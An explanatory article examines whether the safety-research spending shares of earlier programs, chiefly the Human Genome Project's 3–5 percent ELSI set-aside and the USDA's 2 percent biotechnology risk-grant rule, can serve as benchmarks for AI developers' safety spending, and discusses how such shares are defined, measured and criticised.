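# Safety and ethics research shares in other large technology programs as benchmarks for AI

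## What a safety share is and how it is used to judge AI

A technology program's safety share is its spending on safety and ethics research divided by its total spending. Large programs usually spend some of their money studying what harm their technology could do. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA that began in 1990, put three to five percent of its American budget into research on ethical, legal and social questions. Governments that promote nuclear power pay for studies of reactor accidents, and drug companies pay for trials that may show a new medicine to be dangerous. People often compare the safety share of artificial intelligence (AI) with those of older programs to judge whether AI developers take enough care.

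The argument is usually that program X spent p percent on safety and AI developers spend less, so AI developers spend too little. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician with experience of clinical trials, says that quality and safety measures take up about 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug, while AI companies "appear to spend only low single-digit percentages" on checking their models. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues draw the same contrast with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where they think investment in safety often exceeds investment in performance.

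Critics have also used safety shares to judge other technologies. The Wilson Center (2016), a policy institute in Washington, did this for synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed genetic parts. It estimated that research on ethics and risks received one percent or less of US government funding for the field, far below the shares in the Human Genome Project and the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal program for very small materials and devices.

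The argument rests on three claims:

1. A benchmark program spent a certain share of its total on safety.
2. AI developers spend a smaller share.
3. AI's share ought to be at least as large as the benchmark's.

Anyone with access to the budgets can check the two measurements, but the claim that AI ought to match the benchmark is a judgment about two different technologies, and writers often leave it unstated. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, is an exception. It compares spending on AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) with military spending, and openly assumes that spending should be proportional to risk. It argues that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on alignment than on the military must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

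The premise that spending should follow risk gives benchmark shares less support than it seems to. It implies that AI developers should copy the genome project's percentage only if a dollar of AI development carries about as much risk as a dollar of gene mapping did, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI do not believe that. The premise also ignores how much research can reduce the risk. Funding a few experiments that would remove a modest danger makes more sense than funding research that cannot reduce a grave one.

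Janků and colleagues argue that AI differs fundamentally from older high-risk industries because AI systems keep changing, work across many domains and can set off failures in other systems. They therefore want safety requirements to rise with a system's capabilities. This is a reason for AI's safety share to exceed those of older industries, and equally a reason to distrust any particular number taken from those industries.

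### Numerator and denominator

A safety share is safety or ethics research as a fraction of some total, such as one agency's research budget or a whole industry's costs. Whoever measures it has a lot of room to choose both what counts as safety or ethics research and which total to use.

Suppose a government agency runs a $100 million program to develop soil bacteria that feed nitrogen to crops. It spends $2 million on studies of how the bacteria would affect farmers and food prices, and $8 million on research into whether they could spread to wild land and what they would do there. It spends another $30 million on testing each new strain before it leaves the laboratory, and the remaining $60 million on making the strains. Private companies spend $400 million developing similar bacteria and do no research on social effects or spread.

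| What counts as safety | What counts as the program | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Social studies ($2 million) | The agency's program ($100 million) | 2% |
| Social studies and research on spread ($10 million) | The agency's program ($100 million) | 10% |
| Both, plus strain tests ($40 million) | The agency's program ($100 million) | 40% |
| Social studies and research on spread ($10 million) | Agency and companies together ($500 million) | 2% |

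All four rows describe the same spending. An official could tell a legislature that the program devotes 10 percent to safety, a critic could answer that the true figure is 2 percent, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. The 40 percent is the least certain of these numbers, because a test of a new strain shows both how toxic it is and how well it works, and an accountant has no good way to divide the cost between the two.

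The drug figure has this weakness. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* gets 50 to 90 percent by adding the costs of animal experiments, clinical trials, careful manufacturing and abandoned drugs. But clinical trials test both whether a drug works and whether it is safe, and many drugs are abandoned simply because they are ineffective. The author concedes that the ratio depends on the type of disease and on the "definitions used".

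In the same comparison, the denominator for drugs is the whole cost of research and development, while the denominator for AI is mainly the cost of the computation used to train a model. The author suggests that AI companies should spend at least one dollar on assurance for every ten dollars on training. That minimum is about 9 percent of the two combined. It would be a smaller share of a company's full research budget, which also covers salaries and experiments that never lead to a product.

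Some people count staff or publications instead of money, usually because companies do not publish their safety budgets. Olson (2026) counted staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the result as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at four AI companies, or 3.4 percent, but notes that nobody has defined what the 373 have in common. The share of staff may differ from the share of spending, because two researchers can draw the same salary while one uses a hundred times as much computing power, and computing is a large part of AI spending. A decade earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) put safety at about 1 percent of AI researchers and less than 1 percent of funding.

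Publications are an even weaker unit. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety work and other work. The method's main fault, as the author acknowledges, is that it counts every output equally, although a post on one company's front page and an entry in another's index of papers represent quite different amounts of effort.

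Measuring the share by spending does not solve the problem either, because companies have an interest in reporting a large numerator. Janků and colleagues use "safety-washing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. Even a company acting in good faith can find it hard to separate the two. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give dangerous advice, but also makes it a more pleasant product. Counting that training as safety work can make a company's safety share several times larger.

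### Four kinds of safety work

Part of the confusion comes from using "safety" for four activities that different people carry out for different reasons.

**Research on social effects** studies how people and institutions will use a technology. In genetics it is called ELSI research, which Dolan, Lee and Cho describe as the study of the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics and genomics. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* lists typical questions, such as who should have access to a person's genetic information and how insurers, employers and courts may fairly use it. Scholars can answer these questions without testing whether a technology is toxic, infectious or otherwise physically dangerous.

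**Research on physical risks** studies how the technology itself can cause injury or damage. In US nanotechnology budgets, this is environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. In biology, much of it concerns biosafety, the prevention of accidental harm from organisms in laboratories or in the open. In nuclear power, it includes experiments on how reactor fuel behaves when cooling fails. The results are general knowledge that every developer can use, which is one reason governments pay for this research.

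**Routine product testing** establishes whether a particular drug, aircraft or model is fit for use. Companies do most of it, often because they can't legally sell the product without it. Much of it is built-in safety work, which engineers and technicians do as part of ordinary design and production. That work has no budget line of its own, so its cost has to be estimated.

**Regulation** is the work of public bodies that write rules, issue licenses, inspect sites and investigate accidents. The regulator pays the direct cost from its own budget, which is separate from that of the program it regulates. Scholars who look to other industries for lessons about AI often focus on regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, describes studies of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as models for an AI agency, along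 with studies of nuclear liability law and systems for reporting accidents and near misses. Those lessons may be sound, but they don't establish what percentage of a research budget should go to safety.

The four kinds can partly stand in for one another. A strict licensing rule can force companies to pay for years of testing while the government's own research budget stays the same. The research share may therefore be low even when a product is heavily tested, or high when it has had almost no testing.

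An early count of spending on synthetic biology shows the problem with counting ethics and risk research together. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *The Status of U.S. and European Government Funding for Synthetic Biology*, Wilson Center researchers found that the US government had spent around $430 million on the field since 2005, about 4 percent of it on ethical, legal and social questions. That share met the genome project's standard of three to five percent. But the researchers found no projects dedicated to risk assessment, even though the field's products are living organisms that can multiply.

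The closest match in AI for the genome project's share would be spending on questions such as privacy, discrimination and the effects of AI on work. Research on keeping AI systems under control is more like reactor safety research than bioethics, and testing a model before release is like a drug trial. A single figure for "AI safety" may cover any of these, so a fair comparison depends on knowing which ones it includes.

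### Three uses of a benchmark

Even a well-measured share can support different conclusions, depending on what the person citing it wants it to prove.

Someone may cite a safety share only to describe spending, without recommending a level. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy reports that it and the National Institutes of Health devoted 3 to 5 percent of their annual genome budgets to ELSI research. Such a statement depends on accurate records and a clear definition.

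A benchmark can also serve as a precedent by showing that a minimum share was politically possible. NHGRI (2014), the US government's genome research institute, quotes the 1993 mandate from Congress as "not less than 5 percent" of the NIH genome budget. This is a set-aside, a minimum share that a law or a program head reserves for one purpose. Advocates can cite it against the objection that no legislature would tie research money to ethics. Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, points to the genome project as a precedent when she urges Congress to fund a national AI effort that would include money for ethical, legal and social safeguards.

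The precedent fits her proposal because she has in mind a public program whose budget Congress could divide. It applies poorly to the large AI companies, since no legislature appropriates the private money they spend. A political minimum also doesn't show how much was needed, because lawmakers bargain over the percentage and may settle well below the useful amount or above it.

The most ambitious use treats the benchmark as a standard for how much spending is enough. People usually mean this when they say that AI developers spend too little compared with drug companies. This use requires much more evidence than the others, and the percentage itself provides none of it. People making the claim would have to show that the benchmark program spent enough for its own risks, which requires some account of what the money bought. They would also have to show that AI resembles the program in the size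 of its risks and in how far research can reduce them.

Some arguments for more spending on AI safety do not use a benchmark share. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the size of the danger: the United States gave up about 4 percent of its national income in response to a Covid-19 mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts consider the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that large. Other proposals simply state a target, such as the call for AI developers to give a third of their research budgets to safety.

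The benchmark programs' shares differ in what they measure and how they were obtained. A share fixed by law shows what legislators required, which may differ from what an agency spent. A portfolio count, in which an outside group sorts funded projects by subject, depends on that group's judgment of what each project is about. None of the shares below includes regulation.

| Benchmark program | Safety work in the numerator | Denominator | Kind of evidence |
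|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Research on social effects | US agencies' genome budgets | Set-aside, first by program heads and later by law |
| Biotech crops | Research on physical risks | Federal research on agricultural biotechnology | Set-aside by law |
| Synthetic biology | Research on social effects and on physical risks, in separate counts | US government research funding for the field | Portfolio counts by outsiders |
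| Nuclear power | Research on physical risks | Government budgets for nuclear research | Budget records |
| Nanotechnology | Research on physical risks | Federal nanotechnology budget | Agencies' own reports and audits of them |
| Drugs and aircraft | Routine testing of products | Companies' development costs | Estimates of company costs |

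## The Human Genome Project's three to five percent for ethics research

The Human Genome Project was the first US research program to spend part of its own budget on studying its effects on society. Two agencies funded the American side of the project. Throughout the project, the Department of Energy spent 3 percent of its genome budget on research into ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began at 3 percent and moved to 5. Neither agency appears to have set its percentage by estimating how much research the subject needed.

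### How the agencies arrived at the percentages

In October 1988 the NIH presented James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as head of its new genome office. When a reporter asked him a question, Watson promised part of the project's budget to ethics. Juengst (2009), the first director of the resulting program, describes this in *Self-Critical Federal Science* as Watson's unilateral decision. In an interview on the Academy of Achievement's *James D. Watson*, Watson recalled that he suddenly had to hold a press conference and said "without thinking" that the project would spend three percent of its money on ethics. He also called it probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

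Any leader of the project would probably have made some promise about ethics, so the size of the commitment was more surprising than its subject. The National Academy of Sciences and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had both discussed ethical problems in their planning reports for the project. Eugenics had given American states a rationale for sterilizing people by force, and many people feared that employers and insurers would use genetic tests against them.

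The Department of Energy followed under pressure, settling on 3 percent. In 1989 Al Gore, then a senator, learned at a hearing that the department had reserved nothing for ethics. He told an official that a set-aside would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously, and asked for "a comparable commitment of money", according to Dolan, Lee and Cho in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022). Watson warned the department that if it did not fund ethics directly, Congress would "chop your head off", according to Hanna (1995) in *Society's Choices*, an Institute of Medicine volume.

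The NIH share for ethics research reached 5 percent in 1991, and Watson suggested that it could rise to 10 percent by 1996, but it never did. In June 1993 Congress passed the NIH Revitalization Act, which required at least 5 percent. The NIH had already been spending at that rate for about two years.

None of the accounts by participants and historians mentions an estimate of how much harm genetic information could do, or of how much research would prevent it. Such an estimate is also unlikely because the agencies fixed the share before anyone had listed the research questions or worked out what answering them would cost. Watson promised the money in October 1988, and the NIH first asked scholars for proposals in March 1989. The working group that was to advise on ethics held its first formal meeting that September, and Hanna describes its early mission as studying what should be studied.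 A workshop drew up priorities for policy research only in January 1991.

People who wanted a different share had no calculation to support it either. The sociologist Troy Duster, who led the working group for a time in 1996, called it absurd to spend 95 percent on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences, and asked about splitting the money 50:50.

Other governments later chose similar shares. Dolan and colleagues list a Dutch genomics program that earmarked 4 percent of €189 million in 2001, another that allocated 5 percent in 2004, and Norwegian programs in biotechnology and nanotechnology that allocate 2 to 5 percent. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the American program as a model for others around the world, so the later numbers probably derive from Watson's, and their similarity is weak evidence that such a share is right. Congress settled on 2 percent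 when it reserved money for research on the risks of biotech crops, and some proposals for AI copy the genome program directly.

### Five percent of what?

The 1993 requirement is now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. Each year the director of the genome institute must make at least 5 percent of the "amounts appropriated to carry out subsection (a)" available for proposals on ethical and legal issues. Subsection (a) gives the institute's general purpose as characterizing the structure and function of the human genome. The activities it lists include planning, research grants, training, international coordination and communication, and the ethics proposals themselves. It does not limit the base for the 5 percent to money for outside researchers.

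The institute applies the percentage more narrowly. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, a poster for applicants, gives the base as the extramural budget, which funds researchers outside the institute. Writers on the program use both descriptions. Dolan and colleagues write that Congress required 5 percent of the genome center's budget, and later that the institute allocates at least 5 percent of its extramural research budget. The narrow reading makes the required sum considerably smaller, but it makes some sense, since the law reserves the money for proposals and outside researchers submit them.

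In 2023 the set-aside came to $23.53 million. If that was exactly 5 percent, the extramural budget was

$23.53 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ $471 million.

The institute's total budget is larger because it also covers in-house laboratories and staff. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), a presentation by the institute's then acting director, gives the 2026 appropriation as $663.2 million. The 2023 set-aside is roughly 3.5 percent of that amount, though the two figures come from different years. Five percent of the appropriation would be about $33 million, nearly $10 million more than the institute set aside in 2023.

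For four earlier years Dolan and colleagues give both the ethics budget and its base:

| Year | ELSI budget | Extramural research budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $21 million | $391 million | 5.37% |
| 2019 | $21 million | $405 million | 5.19% |
| 2020 | $22 million | $430 million | 5.12% |
| 2021 | $23 million | $437 million | 5.26% |

The institute has met the minimum every year but never gone far above it, as often happens with set-asides. A director who has satisfied the law has little reason to take more money from other research, and critics find it hard to argue that an agency is neglecting the subject when it spends what Congress asked for.

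The law also lets the director go below 5 percent after certifying to two committees of Congress that too few proposals on ethical issues meet the legal requirements for funding. This exception depends on the supply of eligible proposals, not on changes in the risks of genetics. Because the genome budget has grown, the set-aside rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about 15 times that amount in 2023.

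By the end of fiscal year 1999, the NIH had spent more than $58 million on the ethics program and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. Because the department kept its share at 3 percent and supplied about a quarter of the ethics money, the combined American share was below the often-quoted 5 percent. Neither percentage covers the project's foreign partners or the private companies developing genetic tests.

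*Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) puts the NIH program's total at nearly $317 million for more than 480 projects, or roughly $660,000 each. NIH awarded more than four fifths of that money after 1999, and the genome project ended in 2003. A permanent institute therefore funded much of the work that people credit to the project's ethics budget, and it kept reserving the percentage for ethics after the sequencing was finished.

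### Who held the money and how they gave it out

The genome center at the NIH, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, held the larger of the two budgets. It awarded most of the money as research grants, using the same process that the NIH uses for biology. The center published a call for proposals with a list of topics, and NIH staff sent each scholar's application to a panel of reviewers from bioethics, law, theology, psychology, genetics and other fields. The center's advisory council then conducted a second review.

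Ethics proposals had no permanent review panel. NIH staff assembled different reviewers for each application, which they justified by saying that the proposals varied. Hanna objected that this left nobody with an overall view of what the program was considering.

A working group of seven people also advised both agencies. Its first chair was Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist who headed the Hereditary Disease Foundation. The group proposed topics, held workshops and set up task forces on subjects such as insurance. Some members were investigators on funded projects, though Hanna found no evidence that they influenced the choice of grants. The agencies paid for the group's activities from their administrative budgets, so the set-aside does not include everything they spent on ethics.

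The first round of grants gave eight investigators a total of nearly $900,000 for projects with titles as broad as "Ethical and Legal Implications of Genetic Testing". All eight were white men in academic or science policy posts. By September 1991 the center had funded 25 grants and ten conferences.

Over time the program's staff learned to issue narrower calls for research, each on one problem, such as testing for inherited cancer risk. They then brought the successful applicants together in a consortium that met regularly. From 2004 they also funded Centers of Excellence, in which ethicists, lawyers and social scientists work with geneticists for several years. The Department of Energy's program was much smaller, and as late as 2000 a single person ran it. It concentrated on privacy, the fair use of genetic information and public education. The department closed it after the first genome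 sequence was complete.

According to the 2023 accounts, $13.8 million, or 60 percent, of the ethics set-aside went to projects that investigators proposed themselves. Another $2.6 million went to training, and $5 million went to activities that the institute initiated, including the Centers of Excellence, an online resource center and a conference. Ethics studies inside larger genomics projects received only $0.7 million. Some genomics programs require applicants to include an ethics component, but if a program pays for that component from its own budget, the spending isn't counted in the set-aside.

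### What the scholars studied

The 1990 NIH call listed nine topics, including privacy, the fair use of genetic information, psychological responses to test results, genetic counseling, reproductive decisions, the history of eugenics, and the ownership of genetic data and inventions. A philosophical topic covered how to define health and disease and whether genes determine who people are.

None of the nine was a physical hazard, since reading a person's DNA does not injure anyone. The NIH already had a separate body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, to oversee the safety of experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. It grew out of a debate that began in 1975. A list of issues in the U.S. Department of Energy's archive comes closest to an exception, because it includes whether genetically modified foods are safe for people and the environment.

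The three to five percent of the Human Genome Project's budget set aside for ethics went to research on social effects, which is cheap. A law professor needs a salary and perhaps an assistant, while a sequencing center also needs machines and chemicals, so 5 percent of the money probably supported well over 5 percent of the people working on the project.

### What came of the research

The program's clearest product is scholarship. Dolan and colleagues write that before the program began, there was almost no literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociological studies. Since then, ELSI scholars have produced thousands of articles and books, and the program has trained successive groups of researchers. Much of this work would probably not exist without the set-aside, since few other sources paid for such research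 on any scale.

Any effect the scholarship had outside universities is harder to establish. The best evidence concerns the rules for genetic testing and research, where the work can be traced from a grant to a rule.

Cystic fibrosis was the first large case. Soon after researchers found the gene for this fatal lung disease, laboratories could test whether healthy people carried one faulty copy and might have an affected child. Nobody knew how to counsel large numbers of carriers or how the news would affect them. At Watson's urging, the working group sought money for pilot studies, and in 1991 the genome center called for proposals. Eight institutions shared $1 million to begin work. Hanna expected the results to contribute little to policy because they would arrive too late. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper, it detected 90 to 95 percent of carriers instead of about 70 percent,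 and the Office of Technology Assessment had already published its own report.

She was too pessimistic. Boyer and McEwen report in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the studies were the basis for a 1997 NIH conference on cystic fibrosis screening, and that two medical colleges used the conference's recommendations in their practice guidelines. Six years is slow, but the guidelines told doctors how to use the test.

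The ethics program also changed how the genome project recruited DNA donors. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first reference sequence would come from one person. The scientists did not consider this a serious problem, because they had removed the donor's name. Ethics scholars pointed out that someone might still identify the donor, and that the sequence could then expose the donor's relatives to discrimination too. Staff at both agencies worked with researchers on a procedure for recruiting more donors and obtaining their consent. According to Boyer and McEwen, this was the first time the program's expertise contributed directly to the project's daily work.

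The dispute over stored tissue is the most informative case, because the scholars' advice made scientists' work harder. Researchers had long used old tissue samples without asking the donors, as long as the samples carried no names. In 1995 a group that included ELSI investigators recommended that scientists return to the donors for fresh consent or obtain a formal waiver. Many scientists protested that this would waste time and money and slow medical research. Even so, many of today's consent procedures are based on the recommendations. A later study funded by the program found that most donors were willing to let researchers reuse their samples but wanted to be asked.

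#### The road to the 2008 discrimination law

Supporters often cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information. The program's connection to the law began in 1991, when the working group set up a task force on insurance, which reported in 1993. The task force's recommendations reached the White House group drafting President Clinton's health reform. That reform failed, but a narrower 1996 law on health insurance stopped insurers from treating a genetic predisposition as a preexisting condition when the person had no disease.

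Much of the program's early research was about genetic discrimination, and Boyer and McEwen call it a foundation for the 2008 act. NHGRI says only that the scholarship "contributed momentum". That claim is easier to defend, because fifteen years passed between the task force's report and the act, and many others were working on the problem. Hanna names the Office of Technology Assessment, the Institute of Medicine and the insurance industry's own associations. The working group also had at least one clear failure in this area. In 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to make three changes to its disability rules to protect people with genetic risks. The commission responded but included none of them in its final regulations.

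The record on patents is similarly mixed. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on human genes. The evidence in the case included a federal advisory committee's report that drew on ELSI findings. Yet the 1993 law had named patents as a subject for the program, and Boyer and McEwen acknowledge that the program had no team able to influence patent policy until after 2004. In the early years the working group left commercial questions alone, partly because members thought other staff at the genome center were handling them. Hanna found only one directly relevant grant, of $100,000, for a study of ties between universities and industry. Meanwhile, a dispute over patenting DNA fragments contributed to Watson's resignation.

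Most people who have assessed the program had a connection to it. Boyer and McEwen directed it, Benowitz worked in communications at the institute, and Dolan works at a resource center that the institute funds. Hanna was more detached, but she wrote before most of the results were in. None of them compares the United States with a country that had similar genetic research and no such program. Their evidence supports giving the program considerable credit for consent rules and testing guidelines, and a modest share of the credit for the 2008 act.

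### The critics and the replies

Hanna mainly complained that the program had promised policy but had no means of making it. The genome center wrote of setting rules for confidentiality, counseling and the qualifications of clinicians. Hanna thought these were "awesome goals for an entire government", but the center had given them to a working group of seven advisers with no authority. The grantees published in academic journals, and nobody had the job of turning their findings into advice legislators could use.

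At a hearing in 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, how a useful recommendation from the ethics research would reach Congress. She described a route through the health department to the White House and said that, to her knowledge, no recommendation had yet taken it. The next year, a House committee concluded that there was "no existing policy process" that would use the results.

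The program's defenders largely concede this. Boyer and McEwen write that neither the working group nor the grant program was well placed to develop policy. In 1996 an outside review recommended a separate advisory committee on genetics under the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the Secretary chartered one in 1998, which let the program concentrate on research. Dolan and colleagues agree with other scholars that requiring ELSI research to show a direct effect on policy would be a mistake, but they want its funders to say clearly who is responsible for carrying results to policymakers. The remedy for the early failure was a body with a mandate and access to decision-makers. A higher percentage would have paid for more articles without solving the problem.

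The program also depends on the institution whose work it examines. The dispute over this peaked in 1996, when Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy had to have limits because it was not a free-standing commission. He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered the outside review. It found the group's mandate too broad for any single body, and the remaining members resigned. The advisory groups that followed mostly analyzed grants and suggested priorities.

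Dolan and colleagues take no position on whether Collins meant to curb the group. They are more concerned about the subtler influence of the institute's clinical aims. The institute wants doctors to use genomics, so it needs thousands of study volunteers and patients who accept the tests. It may therefore favor ethics research that helps with those aims over research that questions them. An evaluation in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the grants, and little on the broader social meaning of genetics. The evaluators thought the type of grant on offer might explain the shortage of such analyses, while Dolan and colleagues suspect that the institute's clinical aims explain part of the gap in broader work. Deciding between these explanations would take a new review of what the program has funded and rejected.

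Critics pointed out that the program's first list of issues did not include whether the genome project deserved so much public money. An agency seems unlikely to pay scholars to answer that question about its own largest project.

The usual reply is that ethics scholars who work closely with geneticists hear of problems early and can influence a study while its designers are still making decisions. Boyer and McEwen give the example of the HapMap Project, an international study of genetic variation that began in the early 2000s. Ethics scholars helped decide which populations to include and how to name them, and insisted that researchers consult each community as well as obtain consent from individuals. The consultations slowed the project and frustrated some of the geneticists. This episode, along with the rules on stored tissue, counts against the charge that institute money made the scholars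 docile, but it does not address the complaint about which questions the institute is willing to fund.

A harsher criticism is that the program was public relations. Some insiders and observers called the diversion of funds an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson paid to get his project. Andrews reported hearing him say at a meeting that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done", headed by the former child actress Shirley Temple Black. But he may not have meant it, and Andrews published the story after she had left following a bitter dispute. Other evidence suggests that Watson took the program seriously. He wanted Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist skeptical of the genome project, in the working group, and he pushed the group to take on cystic fibrosis. Colleagues told Hanna that he sincerely believed that scientists should not settle these questions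 alone.

Watson may well have had both motives. Which one drove him matters little for using the percentage as a benchmark, because whether he picked a number that sounded serious or one that would satisfy Congress, he didn't work out what the research required.

Some scientists regarded the program as welfare for bioethicists and wanted the money for sequencing. Others found the early work too speculative, although some of the projects that seemed most fanciful in the 1990s, on altering genes that children inherit, now inform the debate about gene editing. Clinical geneticists argued that ethics scholars exaggerated the dangers of genetic information and so encouraged the fear and stigma they were supposed to prevent. This charge is harder to dismiss, because scholars who depend on grants for studying a danger have some incentive to find one.

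### The program in 2025 and 2026

The 5 percent requirement is still law and the ELSI program continues, but the institute that houses it has lost staff. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services made large cuts that fell heavily on NIH communications, policy and education offices. Contingent Magazine's *The Losses*, by a former contractor, describes how the genome institute lost its whole communications office, including a program, separate from the ELSI grants, that recorded the history of genomics and the effects of eugenics on it.

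The institute's budget has been safer than its staff. The president's budget request for 2026 proposed $27.9 billion for the NIH and, as Hutter presents it, gave no separate figure for the genome institute. Congress instead appropriated $47.5 billion for the NIH, including the institute's $663.2 million. For 2027 the president has requested $620 million for the institute, a cut of about 6.5 percent. If the set-aside stays at the proportion calculated above, it would fall from about $23.5 million to about $22 million. A fixed percentage automatically passes on a cut to the whole budget, even if nobody has decided that ethics research is less necessary.

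In May 2026 the institute's staff asked its advisory council to clear a renewal of the main call for ethics grants. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposes only minor changes, mostly to simplify the language. It offers exploratory grants of one to three years and larger grants of up to five, on topics ranging from the design of genomic research to people's beliefs about genomics. The institute also helps fund Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy's *ELSI Genomics Postdoctoral Training Program* at the University of Pennsylvania, which is taking applications for summer 2027.

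## Biotechnology: a two percent rule for crops and outside counts of biosafety research

US law requires the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to put at least 2 percent of its spending on biotechnology research into grants for studying the risks of genetically engineered plants, animals and microbes. Unlike the genome project's percentage, which paid for research on social effects, this money pays for research on physical risks, such as whether an engineered grass could become a weed, or whether a crop that makes its own insect poison also kills useful insects.

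Synthetic biology has no such minimum. The best evidence of how much of its research funding goes to safety comes from the Wilson Center, whose researchers twice searched government grants and totaled what they found.

### The rule and its base

Congress created the grant program in the 1990 farm bill, with a minimum of 1 percent. It raised the minimum to 2 percent in the 2002 farm bill (*Public Law 107–171*) and has not changed it since.

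The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, requires the Secretary of Agriculture to fund risk grants with 2 percent of the department's outlays for research on biotechnology, "as defined and determined by the Secretary". The Secretary can therefore decide which research the rule covers without asking Congress. For example, the Code also sets up the Agricultural Genome to Phenome Initiative, which supports research linking the genomes of crops and livestock to how well they grow. The rule applies to the initiative's budget only if the Secretary counts its work as biotechnology rather than ordinary breeding research.

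The department's calls for proposals give the sum available for grants but not the biotechnology spending behind it. The rule still implies a ceiling on that spending. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), the department's main grant-making agency, offered about $5.5 million for 2024 in NIFA's *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program*. If that was at least 2 percent of the base, the base was at most

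$5.5 million ÷ 0.02 = $275 million.

For 2026, NIFA offered $5.0 million, which lowers the ceiling to $250 million. The department withheld at least the required two percent only if it spent no more than that on what it defines as biotechnology research.

The grants have grown since the 1990s. USDA offered $1.7 million in its *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program; Fiscal Year 1994; Solicitation of Applications* (1994) and $1.5 million in its *Biotechnology Risk Assessment Research Grants Program for Fiscal Year 2000* (2000). More recent sums come from two award announcements, Fruit Growers News' *USDA grants assist in science-based biotechnology risk assessment* (2015) and Lab Manager's *NIFA Biotechnology Grants Put Science at Center of Food Safety Policy* (2017), and from NIFA's call for 2019.

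| Year | Money for grants | Largest base at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (awards) | More than $4 million | A little over $200 million |
| 2017 (awards) | Nearly $5.4 million | $270 million |
| 2019 (call) | $3.5 million | $175 million |
| 2024 (call) | $5.5 million | $275 million |
| 2026 (call) | $5.0 million | $250 million |

The ceilings for the department's biotechnology research fell by a third between 2017 and 2019 and then rose by more than half. This is probably because officials carried money over from one year to another, gave more than the minimum in some years, or changed what they counted, rather than because the amount of research changed that much. The ceilings are therefore rough, and a single year's figure could mislead.

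The department's compliance with the rule is hard to verify. According to USDA, the program is funded by NIFA (under its earlier name), the Forest Service and the Agricultural Research Service, which runs the department's laboratories. Each sets aside at least 2 percent of its own biotechnology research outlays. USDA gives no figures, and there appears to be no published audit. The law also covers the whole department's outlays, so this calculation would miss biotechnology research in any other agency.

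The evidence is weaker than for the genome institute, where anyone can use published figures to calculate the ethics budget as a share of its base. The 2 percent is best treated as what Congress required, since nobody outside the department can say what it spent.

The base also leaves out the seed companies, which developed most of the engineered crops that farmers grow. The calculation excludes both the cost of developing those crops and the tests the companies run on their own products to satisfy regulators.

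### What the grants study

The program exists to help the federal regulators who decide whether an engineered organism may leave the laboratory. Three agencies share that job: the department's own Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. NIFA lists the questions they have to answer about each organism:

1. Is there a hazard?
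2. How likely is it to occur?
3. How severe and widespread would the harm be?
4. Would the effect go beyond that of an unmodified organism, or of a similar one that breeders made by other means?

The fourth question matters a great deal in farming, because conventional crops also spread pollen, exhaust soils and displace wild plants. A study that finds harm from an engineered crop is of little use to a regulator unless it also measures the harm from the crop farmers would otherwise plant.

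In 1994 the regulators wanted to know how easily genes would pass from crops to their wild relatives, and the inspection service named rye, oats, barley, sorghum and turfgrasses as the species it was worried about. They also asked about plants that carry virus genes to protect them from disease. A virus infecting such a plant might pick up one of those genes and behave differently.

By 2000 American farmers were growing engineered crops commercially, and USDA wanted studies of effects that small field trials might not reveal, such as insects becoming resistant to a crop's built-in poison. Recent calls for research proposals also cover gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to more offspring than normal inheritance allows and so can spread through a wild population. They also put more emphasis on fish, insects and microbes, which are harder to contain than corn.

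The definition of safety work changed along with the topics. In 2000 the department refused to fund "risk management research", which included any project aimed mainly at reducing the effects of a particular engineered organism. A scientist could get a grant to find out whether an engineered grass would spread, but not to develop a way to stop it. The 2002 law made management practices its first research priority, and the calls for 2024 and 2026 invite work on confining organisms and limiting the damage if they escape. Safety shares from the 1990s and the 2020s would therefore cover different work, even though the program kept its name.

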